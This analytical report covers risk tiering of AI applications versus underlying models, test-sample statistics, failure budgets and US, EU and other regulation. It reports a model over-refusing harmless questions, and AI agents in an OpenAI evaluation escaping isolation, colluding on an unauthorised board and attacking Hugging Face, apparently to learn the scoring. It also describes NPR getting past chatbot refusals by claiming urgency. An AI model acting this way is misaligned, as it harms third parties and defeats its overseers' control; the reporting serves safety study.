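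NPR ran its own test of five chatbots. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that chatbots were recommending candidates. According to Bot Mutiny, all five declined when first asked. NPR then got past most of the refusals by telling the chatbots that the user was in a hurry, and after two or three prompts all but Gemini had given a list of candidates to a liberal or conservative voter. The test was small and covered only New York races, but it would have recorded five refusals if NPR had asked each question only once.

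### The person who relies on the answer

Advice that is correct in general can be bad for a particular person. Paying off a high-interest debt quickly is sensible for someone with savings, but someone without savings might then be unable to pay the rent.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this difference using health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in those fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, depending on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another language model then rated the safety of each piece of advice from 1 to 7, once without a client's profile and once with one.

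Without a client profile, the advice scored about 5 ("safe"). The same advice scored 5 or 6 for clients with low vulnerability but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for those with high vulnerability. This happened with all three models and with both health and financial advice.

Kempermann and colleagues found that describing the client's circumstances in each question did not fully close the gap. They added one, three or five facts about the client, and some gap remained both with the facts that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention and with those that professionals considered most important for safety.

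The exact scores deserve little weight, because a language model produced them and the researchers didn't check them against human experts' ratings on a large scale. The direction of the result is easier to trust, and it matters for how organisations classify applications. A wealth manager and a debt charity could build chatbots on the same model that give the same advice. The charity's clients would be at much greater risk, which the charity would know but the model's developer would not.

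Professional users can also change the result. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians on questions about skin conditions, giving them a language model's answers and citations without telling them that some of the answers were wrong. As the title indicates, the model made the physicians more accurate overall but also led some to rely on it when they shouldn't have.

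A model's accuracy doesn't determine the accuracy of a doctor who uses it. Suppose a model is right 86% of the time. A doctor who accepts every answer will also be right 86% of the time. A doctor who corrects half of the model's errors and accepts all its right answers will be right 93% of the time. But if that doctor also replaces one in ten of the model's right answers with a wrong one, the doctor will be right only about 84% of the time (0.86 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.5), which is worse than the model alone.

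Members of the public can do much worse with a model's help than the model does alone. In a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues, language models working alone were far better at identifying the conditions in written medical scenarios than people using the same models. Those people did no better than a control group who used their usual sources of information.

### Singapore's tests of real applications

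Since so much can change between the model and the user, some organisations test the finished application. In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit owned by a Singapore government agency, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to learn how to do this. The pilot brought together 16 specialist testing firms and 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications. The testers had to be independent of the organisation that built or deployed the application, and had to test the whole application, not only its model. Three of the cases show how much the tests depended on what the application was used for.

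Changi General Hospital had an application that summarises medical reports and recommends how to monitor each patient afterwards. The testing firm, Softserve, compared the application's final recommendation with an expert's. It also checked the facts the model had extracted from the reports, then used ordinary software to apply the standard medical guideline to those facts. If the final recommendation was wrong, the hospital could tell whether the application had misread the report or misapplied the guideline.

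Changi Airport's chatbot answers travellers' questions. One firm tried thousands of times to make it produce unsafe content. Another invented different kinds of traveller and generated many unusual questions for them to ask. A chatbot that refused every question would do very well in a test for unsafe content but would be useless to travellers. The airport also wanted to know how often its chatbot refused questions it should have answered.

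The financial technology company Tookitaki had an assistant for staff who investigate money laundering. Its tester introduced missing values, wrong numbers and logical errors into 100 typical queries to see how the assistant handled messy data. The tests also checked whether the assistant's text included the correct names, dates and amounts.

The organisers didn't ask to see the test results, so the pilot's published findings cover testing rather than how well the applications worked. Testers rarely used standard benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for unsafe content. They had trouble finding or creating suitable test data in 13 of the 17 cases. Standard measures could also hide the most important errors. A common score for summaries may count every fact equally, but a single error, such as the wrong number of polyps in a colonoscopy report, can make the whole summary unacceptable.

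A pilot like this can't show how often such applications fail, or whether the testers found the problems that later affected users. Most testers used only a few hundred test cases. If 300 independent cases produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a hospital that produces 200,000 summaries a year would have about 2,000 failures.

Catching rare failures takes far more test cases than people tend to expect. If a failure happens once in 10,000 times, 10,000 independent prompts give only a 63% chance of seeing it even once, and reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000. In the pilot's report, the co-founder of one testing firm mistakenly writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough for 99.99% confidence.

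According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, some participants wanted common standards so that two testers examining the same application would reach the same result. The organisers opened a consultation on voluntary testing guidelines for four risks: invented information, undesirable content, data leaks and deliberate attacks.

### What developers warn about and what goes wrong

Deployers who can't afford such tests may rely on the model's documentation. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined about 460,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, and found that only 14% had a section on risks. In most of those sections, the developer had not filled in the template.

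Rao and colleagues sorted the risks that developers did mention into categories and compared them with 869 events in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm involving AI. The table shows the five categories that account for most of the incidents.

| Category | Share of risks in model cards | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
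| Technical failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

Developers' two main concerns cover about half of the incidents, so their warnings are useful. The largest gap is in malicious use, which mostly means fraud, scams and manipulation. In one incident, scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. The closest model card warning that Rao and colleagues mention is that a video model "outputs realistic faces". The warning is accurate, but a deployer can't learn from it who might be harmed or how.

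The incident figures come from news reports, and journalists are more likely to hear about a deepfake scam than about a bank that wrongly refuses loans, so the figures probably understate the share of less visible failures. The model cards date from July 2024 or earlier, and many come from individual developers, so they may not represent what large companies publish now.

### What model scores still predict

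Model scores are a better guide to which of two models will do better in an application than to how well either will do. In the table of factual questions above, the five models rank in the same order without documents as they do with documents that contain the answer, even though their scores rise from under 10% to over 80%. The order changes only slightly when the documents are poor.

Safety rankings were fairly stable too. In the tests by An and colleagues, the same three models were the least safe with and without documents. Gemma-7B moved up the ranking when it had documents, partly because it was bad at using them. It also refused 22% of harmless questions, while most other models refused fewer than 5%. Qwen was the exception in the newer study. It was the third safest of five models without documents and the least safe when the documents contained harmful information.

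A model's known weaknesses also tend to carry over to applications built on it. Many of the questions that produced unsafe answers without documents also produced unsafe answers with documents. If a model reads charts poorly in a benchmark, a hospital that uses it to read scanned forms should expect errors and test that part of its application most thoroughly.

Results from deliberate attacks transfer less reliably. An and colleagues found that prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards often stopped working once the software added documents to the model's input. But attackers can adapt their prompts to the application, so this finding is only weak evidence that an application will resist attack.

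A hospital choosing among ten models can reasonably use published scores to narrow them to two or three, then test those in its own software with its own records and doctors.

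## Risks that an application's tier can miss

A hospital can test a model with its own records and doctors because it knows how it wants to use the model. The model's developer usually doesn't know this, and researchers disagree about how much a developer can do for safety without knowing.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. One of their examples is phishing, where a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The web page behind the link is harmful, but it is not part of the model's input when it writes the email. A model would have to refuse to write any emails to be sure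 of refusing every phishing email.

They make the same argument about weapons and propaganda. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask about ordinary laboratory work, so a model could avoid ever helping only by refusing all bioengineering requests. A model that never wrote anything false could still summarise real news stories for a propagandist, who would add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones did.

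They therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They also favour monitoring accounts, because an analyst can look back over hundreds of requests from one customer, while a model has to accept or refuse each request as it arrives.

Their claim is mainly about misuse, and they consider it weaker for problems such as bias and accidents. They also accept that a model should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are wrong however they are used. They listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, then withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person consented. They still think it is a reasonable trade-off for a model to refuse all intimate images, but not all emails. The model lacks the context it needs in both cases, but refusing all emails would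 prevent more useful work.

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied in May 2024 with a post titled *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. O'Keefe agreed with many of their points but objected to the general rule. Some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and deciding where each belongs takes careful judgement.

The phishing argument still holds for a model that only writes text, but it is weaker for an agent that also builds the web page and sends the messages, because that agent has information about most of the scheme. Narayanan and Kapoor's view of testing has held up well. They wanted testers to look for early signs of new abilities, such as automating a whole cyberattack, instead of asking whether people could misuse a model, since the answer is always yes. Developers' capability thresholds now serve roughly that purpose. But they also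 expected developers to avoid looking too hard, because a company that finds a dangerous ability has to admit to releasing it knowingly. OpenAI's announcement that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold is a counterexample.

O'Keefe's position has a practical advantage for small deployers, because a safeguard in the model protects every application built on it, including the café's, whose owner will never buy a separate filter. However, anyone who can download a model may be able to train the safeguard away. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) divides safeguards into those in the training data, those in the trained model and those in the system around it. It recommends combining them, arguing that each kind has typical failures when used alone. This supports O'Keefe's objection to ruling out either level, but it doesn't establish which level suits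 a particular harm.

### Upstream and downstream

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call the testing of a general model "upstream" safety and the assessment of a product in its place of use "downstream" safety. In their example, a humanoid robot in a care home may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit its force. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, who need to be able to disable the robot's autonomy before they approach.

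Engineers have tried to analyse parts separately from their use, which McDermid and colleagues found difficult. One of these researchers advised on an electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might fit one motor to each wheel, two at the front and one on the rear axle, or motors at the rear only. Covering every arrangement was harder than analysing one actual car, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

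Downstream and upstream safety work also have very different standards. Downstream engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations, while upstream tests have found that attempts to get around a model's safeguards succeed tens of percent of the time. Because the risk depends on how a model is used, McDermid and colleagues don't conclude that such models are unacceptable.

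Downstream analysis has a serious weakness when the product contains a language model. It relies on knowing how each part can fail, and a hospital that rents access to a model can't inspect it. McDermid and colleagues suggest that model testers could describe general ways models go wrong, and engineers could then work out what each would mean in a particular setting. For a self-driving car, "conditions differ from the training data" might become "German road signs differ from French ones, so the car detects them too late". For the hospital, "drops items from long lists" might become "omits an allergy". McDermid and colleagues present this as a research programme, not a finished method.

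*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) takes the downstream view further, drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to argue that safety belongs to a whole system, including its people, and never to one component. By this definition, developers' frameworks mostly address security, because they check whether a model stays within boundaries the developer set. The paper accepts that such boundaries can still reduce real harm. The definition is sound, but it shouldn't excuse a developer from fixing its model. The developer may be able to correct a defect once for everyone, while thousands of deployers would each have to work around it.

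### Deliberate misuse

A tier based only on an application's intended purpose won't reflect misuse, which is by definition outside that purpose. For example, an assessor grading a café's advertising tool considers what happens if it writes a bad advert. But a fraudster could use the same tool to write phishing emails, which can cause harm even when the tool works correctly.

How much this matters depends on what the application lets people ask. If the tool has a form with boxes for the dish, the price and the tone, and always returns 30 words, a criminal could do little with it. If the café instead puts an open chat box on its website and sends whatever visitors type to the model, they can use much of what the model can do, without their own account and at the café's expense. Both versions have the same purpose and would probably get the same tier.

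Model-level evaluation would catch part of this risk. Developers already test whether a model helps with weapons or hacking, and the results are relevant to every product that uses the model, including the café's chat box. Those tests can't identify a phishing email that looks like an ordinary email.

It would be better to base an application's tier on what a hostile user could get from it that they couldn't get as easily elsewhere, which Narayanan and Kapoor call marginal risk. The café's chat box offers little that the model's own website doesn't, apart from anonymity, so a low tier may be right if the café limits how much each visitor can use it. An assistant with access to a chemical company's unpublished methods offers much more, so its tier should be higher.

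Tiering applications can't address risks that come from the underlying model's abilities. If one application refuses a request, an attacker can try another built on the same model, so raising the tier of any single application has little effect. The provider's tests and safeguards matter more for these risks.

Estimates of marginal risk also go out of date. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor reported that openly available models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, but substantial risk in creating intimate images without consent. The estimate for software flaws predates models that can build working attacks on hardened browsers.

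### One defect in many applications

Suppose 300 small businesses each run a low-tier application on the same model, and each application has 2,000 users. If nobody uses more than one of them, a single defect in the model exposes 600,000 people. The table shows the loss if the defect costs 1% of users £40 each, and its grade on the UK government's scale for costs to citizens, covered earlier.

| | One application | All 300 applications |
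|---|---|---|
| Users | 2,000 | 600,000 |
| People who lose money | 20 | 6,000 |
| Total loss | £800 | £240,000 |
| Grade | Negligible | Catastrophic |

Every business has graded its own application correctly. None of them is responsible for the total, and none has the information to calculate it.

A shared model also makes failures happen together. Suppose each application has a 1% chance of failing in any week. On average, three of the 300 will fail each week whether or not they share a model. If the failures are independent, ten or more applications will fail in the same week only about once in 1,000 weeks. If every failure comes from the shared model, all 300 will fail in one week out of 100, and none will fail in the other 99. When they all fail, people can't switch to a competitor, because its product has failed too.

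Engineers call this a common mode failure. McDermid and colleagues give the example of the booking systems for every form of transport failing in the same way at once. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) compares one bad driver with a fleet of self-driving cars that have the same faulty software.

Shared weaknesses can also defeat a safeguard. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and an independent filter blocks 90% of the rest, only 1% get through. But if a company builds the filter from the same model and the filter misses the same requests, 10% get through. Buying a second model from another supplier may help less than expected, because models trained on the same data probably have similar limitations.

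*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that a provider can update its model outside the control of the organisation that runs the application. A tool that passed its tests in March may therefore be running on a different model in April, and that model may have new defects.

Testing the model is the most efficient way to find a shared defect, because one test can protect all 300 businesses, but the test has to cover the right kind of error. An update that corrects mistakes on 3% of tasks and introduces new ones on another 1% will raise the model's average score by two points. The provider may reasonably call that an improvement, but the new mistakes could all occur in a task the 300 applications perform every day.

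A better tiering rule would count exposure by model as well as by application. A company with 40 applications can do this from its own inventory, giving each shared model a tier based on everyone it reaches. The 300 separate businesses can't, so the provider or a regulator would have to do it. The EU's AI Act has a rule of this kind for very large cases. Annex XIII lets the Commission consider a model's reach when deciding whether to designate it as posing systemic risk, and the annex presumes a high impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

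### Products that acquire new uses

People don't always use a product as its maker intended, particularly if they can talk to it about anything. Character.AI offered conversations with fictional characters, which a team could have described as entertainment, but some users, including children, treated the characters as friends or partners.

Several families sued after underage users died. In the best-known case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in Florida in October 2024, a mother alleged that her 14-year-old son became dependent on a chatbot before he died by suicide. These are allegations, and a death like this can have many causes. In October 2026, Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* reported the company's bankruptcy.

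Annex III of the EU's AI Act doesn't list companionship or entertainment, so the product would probably have fallen outside the high-risk tier and its duties. Its provider would have had to tell users that they were talking to AI, but knowing this doesn't necessarily stop a lonely teenager from becoming attached to a character. A regulator could also have acted if it found manipulation that the Act prohibits.

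On an organisation's own scale, the grade would have depended on how the team described the use. A team that wrote "storytelling for adults" would see little worse than a dull or offensive story, and would choose a low grade. Another team grading the same software might list a distressed child among the users, and would then have to consider a possible death, which is catastrophic on Khlaaf's scale, covered earlier.

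Ordinary model tests would probably have missed the problem. Kempermann and colleagues explain that most safety tests examine isolated prompts and responses, without the interface or the pattern of use. A tester might ask a character for advice on self-harm, get a refusal and record a pass. But dependence can develop over months of conversations in which no single reply looks dangerous. Long tests with simulated vulnerable users might reveal some of this dependence, though testers would first have to realise that such users mattered.

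A company can handle this gap better if it treats its first tier assessment as provisional and checks how people actually use the application. It should reassess the application if it finds that many users are children or that users regularly mention self-harm. Small random samples can easily miss rare conversations about suicide, so the company would need software to search for them, which means examining some of the most private things its users write.

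Similarly, staff given an office assistant for drafting emails may start asking it whether they can dismiss an employee.

### Harm without a customer

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. It ran the models as many simultaneous agents, and some broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked, rather than stealing answers.

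Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI for this study. They had more than 1,000 very long transcripts and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. The counts are therefore approximate, though the attack itself isn't in doubt. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, reports that the attacking agents reached four accounts and that researchers considered the attack noisy and stoppable.

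Nobody appears to have published an impact tier for the test, so its tier can only be inferred. A method based on customers would almost certainly have rated it low. The test had no customer, its users were OpenAI's own researchers, and its output was a score, so the worst failure would have seemed to be an inaccurate score. An assessor who started with customers and end-users would not have thought of Hugging Face and its users, because they had no part in the test.

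Internal use was also less protected than public use. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' true capabilities. Much of the activity came from a research model used only inside OpenAI. The company concluded that the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe.

Model-level evaluation did reveal this behaviour, but the harm happened during that evaluation. OpenAI's report also describes earlier signs. Agents had communicated in unexpected ways in May and had caused an outage in early July. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

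A short test before internal use can miss such behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before wider internal use of its agents. The most worrying behaviour in Mythos Preview appeared only later, while the company was monitoring that use. The institute therefore wants companies to rely more on staged deployment and live monitoring.

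A tiering rule could have flagged the OpenAI test if it had covered internal activities and graded their inherent risk. The assessor would have assumed that the isolation had failed, then asked what the agents could reach and whom they could harm. Agents selected for their hacking ability could reach strangers' computers. An assessor who assumed the isolation worked would still have chosen a low tier.

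Assessors need a description of the internal use to apply this rule, and developers don't always provide one. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model was safe for "internal deployment". The reviewers couldn't find comprehensive details of which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight. They also couldn't tell whether "model" meant only the language model or included its tools and memory.

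In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn that investigators who focus on the agents' behaviour may end up making OpenAI's defence for it. They want the official inquiries, including one by the Federal Trade Commission, to examine the design of the environment and managers' decisions. METR's study can't settle those questions, because its scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation process and planned fixes.

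### Rules on uses or rules on models

American lawmakers face the same choice between regulating applications and regulating models. Ben Lorica, who writes about the AI industry, argues for regulating applications in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026). Lorica would by default use "existing laws to govern AI applications within specific sectors and industries", and considers an AI catastrophe fairly unlikely. Health regulators would then handle the hospital's tool, and banking regulators would handle the loan software.

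Lorica doubts that anyone could enforce a pause on self-improving AI without a clear definition of it, since it isn't obvious whether using a coding agent to improve a training process would count. Requiring developers to evaluate internal models before using them to build successors seems more practical to Lorica, though it's unclear who would set the standard. That requirement would cover models that have no customers, which sector laws may not cover.

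Supporters of regulating how AI is used also worry about the side effects of controlling models. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep advanced models away from attackers may divert money and attention from repairing vulnerable computer systems. It adds that heavy controls could concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences outside the model, but they also want anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

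California already has a law on models, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that Narayanan and Kapoor had called rather arbitrary in their 2024 essay.

Several 2026 proposals in Congress also focus on developers. *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026) describes the bipartisan Great American AI Act, which would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models,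 and override state AI laws. A senator could therefore support federal rules on models but oppose either bill because of its effect on state laws.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is among the clearest supporters of rules on models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) adds that Amodei wants a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds its successors, and that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version internally. Amodei has a commercial interest in the outcome. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

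Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, reject the choice between focusing on applications and focusing on models as too narrow. They criticise governments for relying on laws written for other industries and purposes, which is close to what Lorica prefers, but they don't think regulating only the most advanced models is the answer either. They point out that AI depends on data brokers, cloud services, search engines and app stores, which Congress never properly regulated, and they want a new expert agency.

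McDermid and colleagues would divide the work between regulators. A shipping authority could assess an AI tool that plans voyages, but it has neither the legal power nor the staff to deal with risks outside shipping. A national AI regulator would handle those, along with direct uses of general models, such as attempts to influence elections. Each would tell the other about problems that extended into the other's area. This would cover shared failures better than sector regulators could alone. It would cover an internal test like OpenAI's only if the national regulator had authority over models before their release.

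Congress has not settled any of this. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. One of them would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

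## Using the tier and the model's results together

An organisation that uses AI can assess both the application and the underlying model. A hospital, for example, can use an application's impact tier to judge how much a failure would matter and how much evidence it needs before going ahead. It can then use tests of the model and of the finished application to estimate how likely a failure is. A tool that rarely misses an allergy can still belong in a high tier, because a missed allergy is dangerous however rarely it happens.

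### Estimating the number of harmful cases

The hospital can combine the two kinds of information in one calculation:

expected harmful cases = uses × error rate × share of errors not caught × share of uncaught errors causing harm

Suppose its summarising tool produces 100,000 patient summaries a year. One per cent contain an error, staff miss 20% of those errors, and 5% of the missed errors harm a patient. With these invented figures, the hospital should expect ten harmful cases a year:

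100,000 × 1% × 20% × 5% = 10

Now suppose an advertising company uses the same model to draft a million adverts for cafés. The error rate is again 1%, and staff miss half of the errors because they only glance at the drafts. That leaves 5,000 uncaught errors, 25 times as many as in the hospital, but almost none of them do serious harm.

If the hospital switches to a model that makes half as many errors, the expected number of harmful cases falls from ten to five. This reduces the residual risk, but the inherent tier stays the same because an uncaught error could still kill a patient. Lowering the tier could also lead to lighter checking, and if staff then missed 40% of errors instead of 20%, the expected number of harmful cases would return to ten.

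Each part of the calculation needs different evidence.

| Quantity | Where the hospital can get it |
|---|---|
| Uses | Its own records |
| Error rate | Tests of the application on its own patients' records, with the provider's model results as a first guide |
| Share of errors not caught | A trial in which researchers plant errors in summaries and count how many the staff notice |
| Share of uncaught errors causing harm | Incident reports and clinicians' judgement |

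The hospital should do the calculation separately for each serious type of error. Suppose 800 of its 1,000 yearly errors are wrong dates for old appointments, which harm nobody, and 200 are omitted allergies or drugs, which cause all ten harmful cases. A new model could halve the total number of errors by getting 500 more dates right without making patients any safer.

### How many tests are enough

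The hospital can also work backwards from the harm it is willing to accept. If it wants to expect no more than one harmful case a year, the highest error rate it can allow is:

1 ÷ (100,000 × 20% × 5%) = 0.1%

To show that the true rate is below this limit, the hospital has to run enough tests that a worse tool would probably have failed at least one. If a tool fails at rate p, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

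(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To support a limit of 0.1%, the hospital therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. With one failure it would need about 4,750 tests, and with two about 6,300. Before starting, it should choose the number of tests and how many failures it will allow, because testing until the result looks good makes a false pass more likely.

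A tool that meets the limit can still fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only about a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error. The hospital therefore needs either a tool with an error rate far below the limit or a larger test that allows a few failures.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and representative. Running 300 records ten times each doesn't provide 3,000 independent tests. If a tenth of patients have a recorded allergy, only about 300 of 3,000 randomly chosen records test whether the tool omits allergies, so a perfect result shows that it omits fewer than about 1% of them. The hospital could include many more patients with allergies and report their results separately.

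The reviewers make mistakes too. If they notice only 80% of errors, finding none in 3,000 tests supports an upper limit of 0.125% on the error rate, not 0.1%. Reviewing all 3,000 summaries at 15 minutes each would take 750 hours. Few cafés would pay for that much work to check their slogans, and they shouldn't have to. A tier helps an organisation decide which applications justify it.

### Failure budgets

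In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) proposes giving each application a "failure budget", the most failures it may have per 1,000 requests. A team would assign the application to one of four risk classes before choosing a model. The last column of the table applies the 3/n rule to Bajaj's limits.

| Class | Failures allowed per 1,000 requests | Bajaj's examples include | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
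| Decision-critical | 1 | Credit decisions, medical triage | About 3,000 |
| Customer-facing | 5 | Customer service chatbots | About 600 |
| Internal productivity | 20 | Internal search, document summaries | About 150 |
| Experimental | 100 | Prototypes | About 30 |

Bajaj weights failures by severity: three for critical, two for high, one for medium and a half for low. The test counts above are for failures with a weight of one. In the decision-critical class, one critical failure uses up the budget for 3,000 requests, so ruling out a critical failure rate above one in 3,000 would take about 9,000 tests without a failure.

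The proposal sensibly sets a limit for each application rather than each model. Bajaj also wants legal, compliance, product and engineering staff to agree on the limit. This makes them discuss acceptable levels of failure before they come to favor a particular model because of its high benchmark score.

The limits have much weaker support. Bajaj presents the strictest, 0.1%, as consistent with the EU AI Act's high-risk category, the Basel standards for banks and the UK's Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to seek good outcomes for their customers. But Bajaj quotes no numerical limit from any of them, and the reference given for Basel is to DORA, an EU regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms. A company should treat the four limits as one researcher's suggestions and not present them to its regulator as established standards.

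Bajaj's worked example also contains an arithmetic error. A credit tool handles 100,000 requests in a month and has one critical failure and one high one, which together count as five. That is 0.05 per 1,000 requests, or 5% of the budget of 1 per 1,000, so the tool's status should be "healthy". Bajaj's table instead shows 50% of the budget used and a status of "warning". The published budget would allow the tool 33 critical failures a month. A lender that wants a warning after two failures like those in the example needs a budget of about 0.06 per 1,000 requests.

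The class names can also be misleading. A hospital's summarising tool looks like an "internal productivity" application. In that class, a tool with errors in 1% of summaries would use half its budget if each error had a weight of one. But if doctors prescribe from the summaries, the tool belongs in the decision-critical class, where the same errors would use ten times the budget.

Another difficulty is that the formula counts only the failures someone observes. If a hospital's staff stopped checking summaries, they would record fewer failures and the tool would appear to improve. Bajaj classified 36 publicly documented incidents and found that no monitoring alert had gone off in 53% of them. Those incidents came from sources such as court documents and press reports, so the percentage doesn't apply to AI failures in general, but it shows why a budget needs regular audits.

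### From intake to approval

An organisation can't tier or test AI applications it doesn't know about. *Risk Tiering AI Use Case* (Kaganovich and Chuvakin, 2026) draws on the pair's work advising Google Cloud's customers. It recommends a formal inventory that lists every AI system with its purpose, its risk classification and the person responsible. It also recommends that companies search for tools that staff have adopted without permission.

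OSFI, Canada's federal supervisor of banks and insurers, expects something similar in *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect on 1 May 2027. Under the guideline, firms survey the whole organisation for models, including those from outside suppliers, and give each new one a provisional rating. They can confirm the rating when they review or approve the model. Work can then start before all the evidence is available, but someone has to make sure the provisional rating doesn't become permanent by default.

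Kaganovich and Chuvakin suggest rating an application by how much authority the AI has, whether it can choose its own steps, what data it can reach and whom a failure would affect. They put failures that affect customers in the higher-risk group and failures that affect employees in the middle one. They include automated HR screening in the middle group, reasoning that the risk stays largely inside the company, but this overlooks job applicants, who are outside it. They call the categories illustrative, so a company can move such a tool to the higher-risk group.

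Supervisors differ on whether safeguards should affect the rating. OSFI expects the inherent rating, which ignores safeguards, to determine how thoroughly a firm reviews and monitors a model, who can approve it and how soon the firm must rate it again. It considers residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, useful for senior managers but doesn't expect it to be the main basis for oversight. In Jersey, firms consider the strength of human checks when they decide whether an application is material. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, under the consultation draft of Singapore's guidelines, firms would assess materiality both before and after controls and consider at least impact, complexity and reliance.

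Recording both figures is the most useful of these approaches. The inherent figure shows how bad things could get if a safeguard failed, and the difference between the two shows how much the firm depends on its safeguards.

*Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey’s financial services sector* (July 2026), from the island's financial regulator, the JFSC, gives an unusually concrete list of possible controls for each level. The guidance creates no new legal requirements, and firms don't have to use it as a checklist.

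| Impact | When it is likely to apply | Possible controls |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A narrow use, unlikely to have material consequences if wrong | An entry in the AI register, a named owner, basic supplier and data checks, user guidance, a test before use, periodic review |
| Medium | The AI informs decisions, but a person meaningfully reviews any that matter | Formal approval, a written risk assessment, structured testing, defined human oversight, limits on use, a route for reporting incidents |
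| Higher | The AI could materially affect customers, core operations or regulated activity | Senior approval, independent validation, stronger monitoring and change control, a fallback or manual override, periodic reassessment |

The bank whose software summarises loan applicants' statements could argue for medium impact if its loan officers also check the statements. If they read only the summary, their review isn't a meaningful check against a missed payment the software invented, so the AI application belongs in the higher level. The JFSC also lists lending decisions among its examples of higher-impact uses.

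The table doesn't include a number of test cases, so a firm has to set its own, using a calculation like the one above. The type of case matters too. In the JFSC's example, a tool helps check new customers for signs of money laundering, and the firm tests it on cases with known warning signs. A random sample of honest customers would contain too few of these cases to show whether the tool misses them.

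After seeing the model's results, the person approving the application can accept it, reject it, or accept it with conditions. Under OSFI's guideline, for example, a firm can limit a model's use or add safeguards if the review finds a weakness. The bank could let its tool summarise income and regular bills, where it tested well, but require loan officers to look up missed payments themselves.

The approver also has to know that the safeguards exist in practice. Kaganovich and Chuvakin dismiss a written rule that an AI must not access certain data as "governance theater" if nothing in the software enforces it. Their example is a company that filters prompts on its website but leaves a second route to the model unfiltered. They would not count any control that a company can't verify with software. This is a good rule for access permissions and filters, but it would exclude a pharmacist's check,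 which a hospital can verify only by observing people or planting errors.

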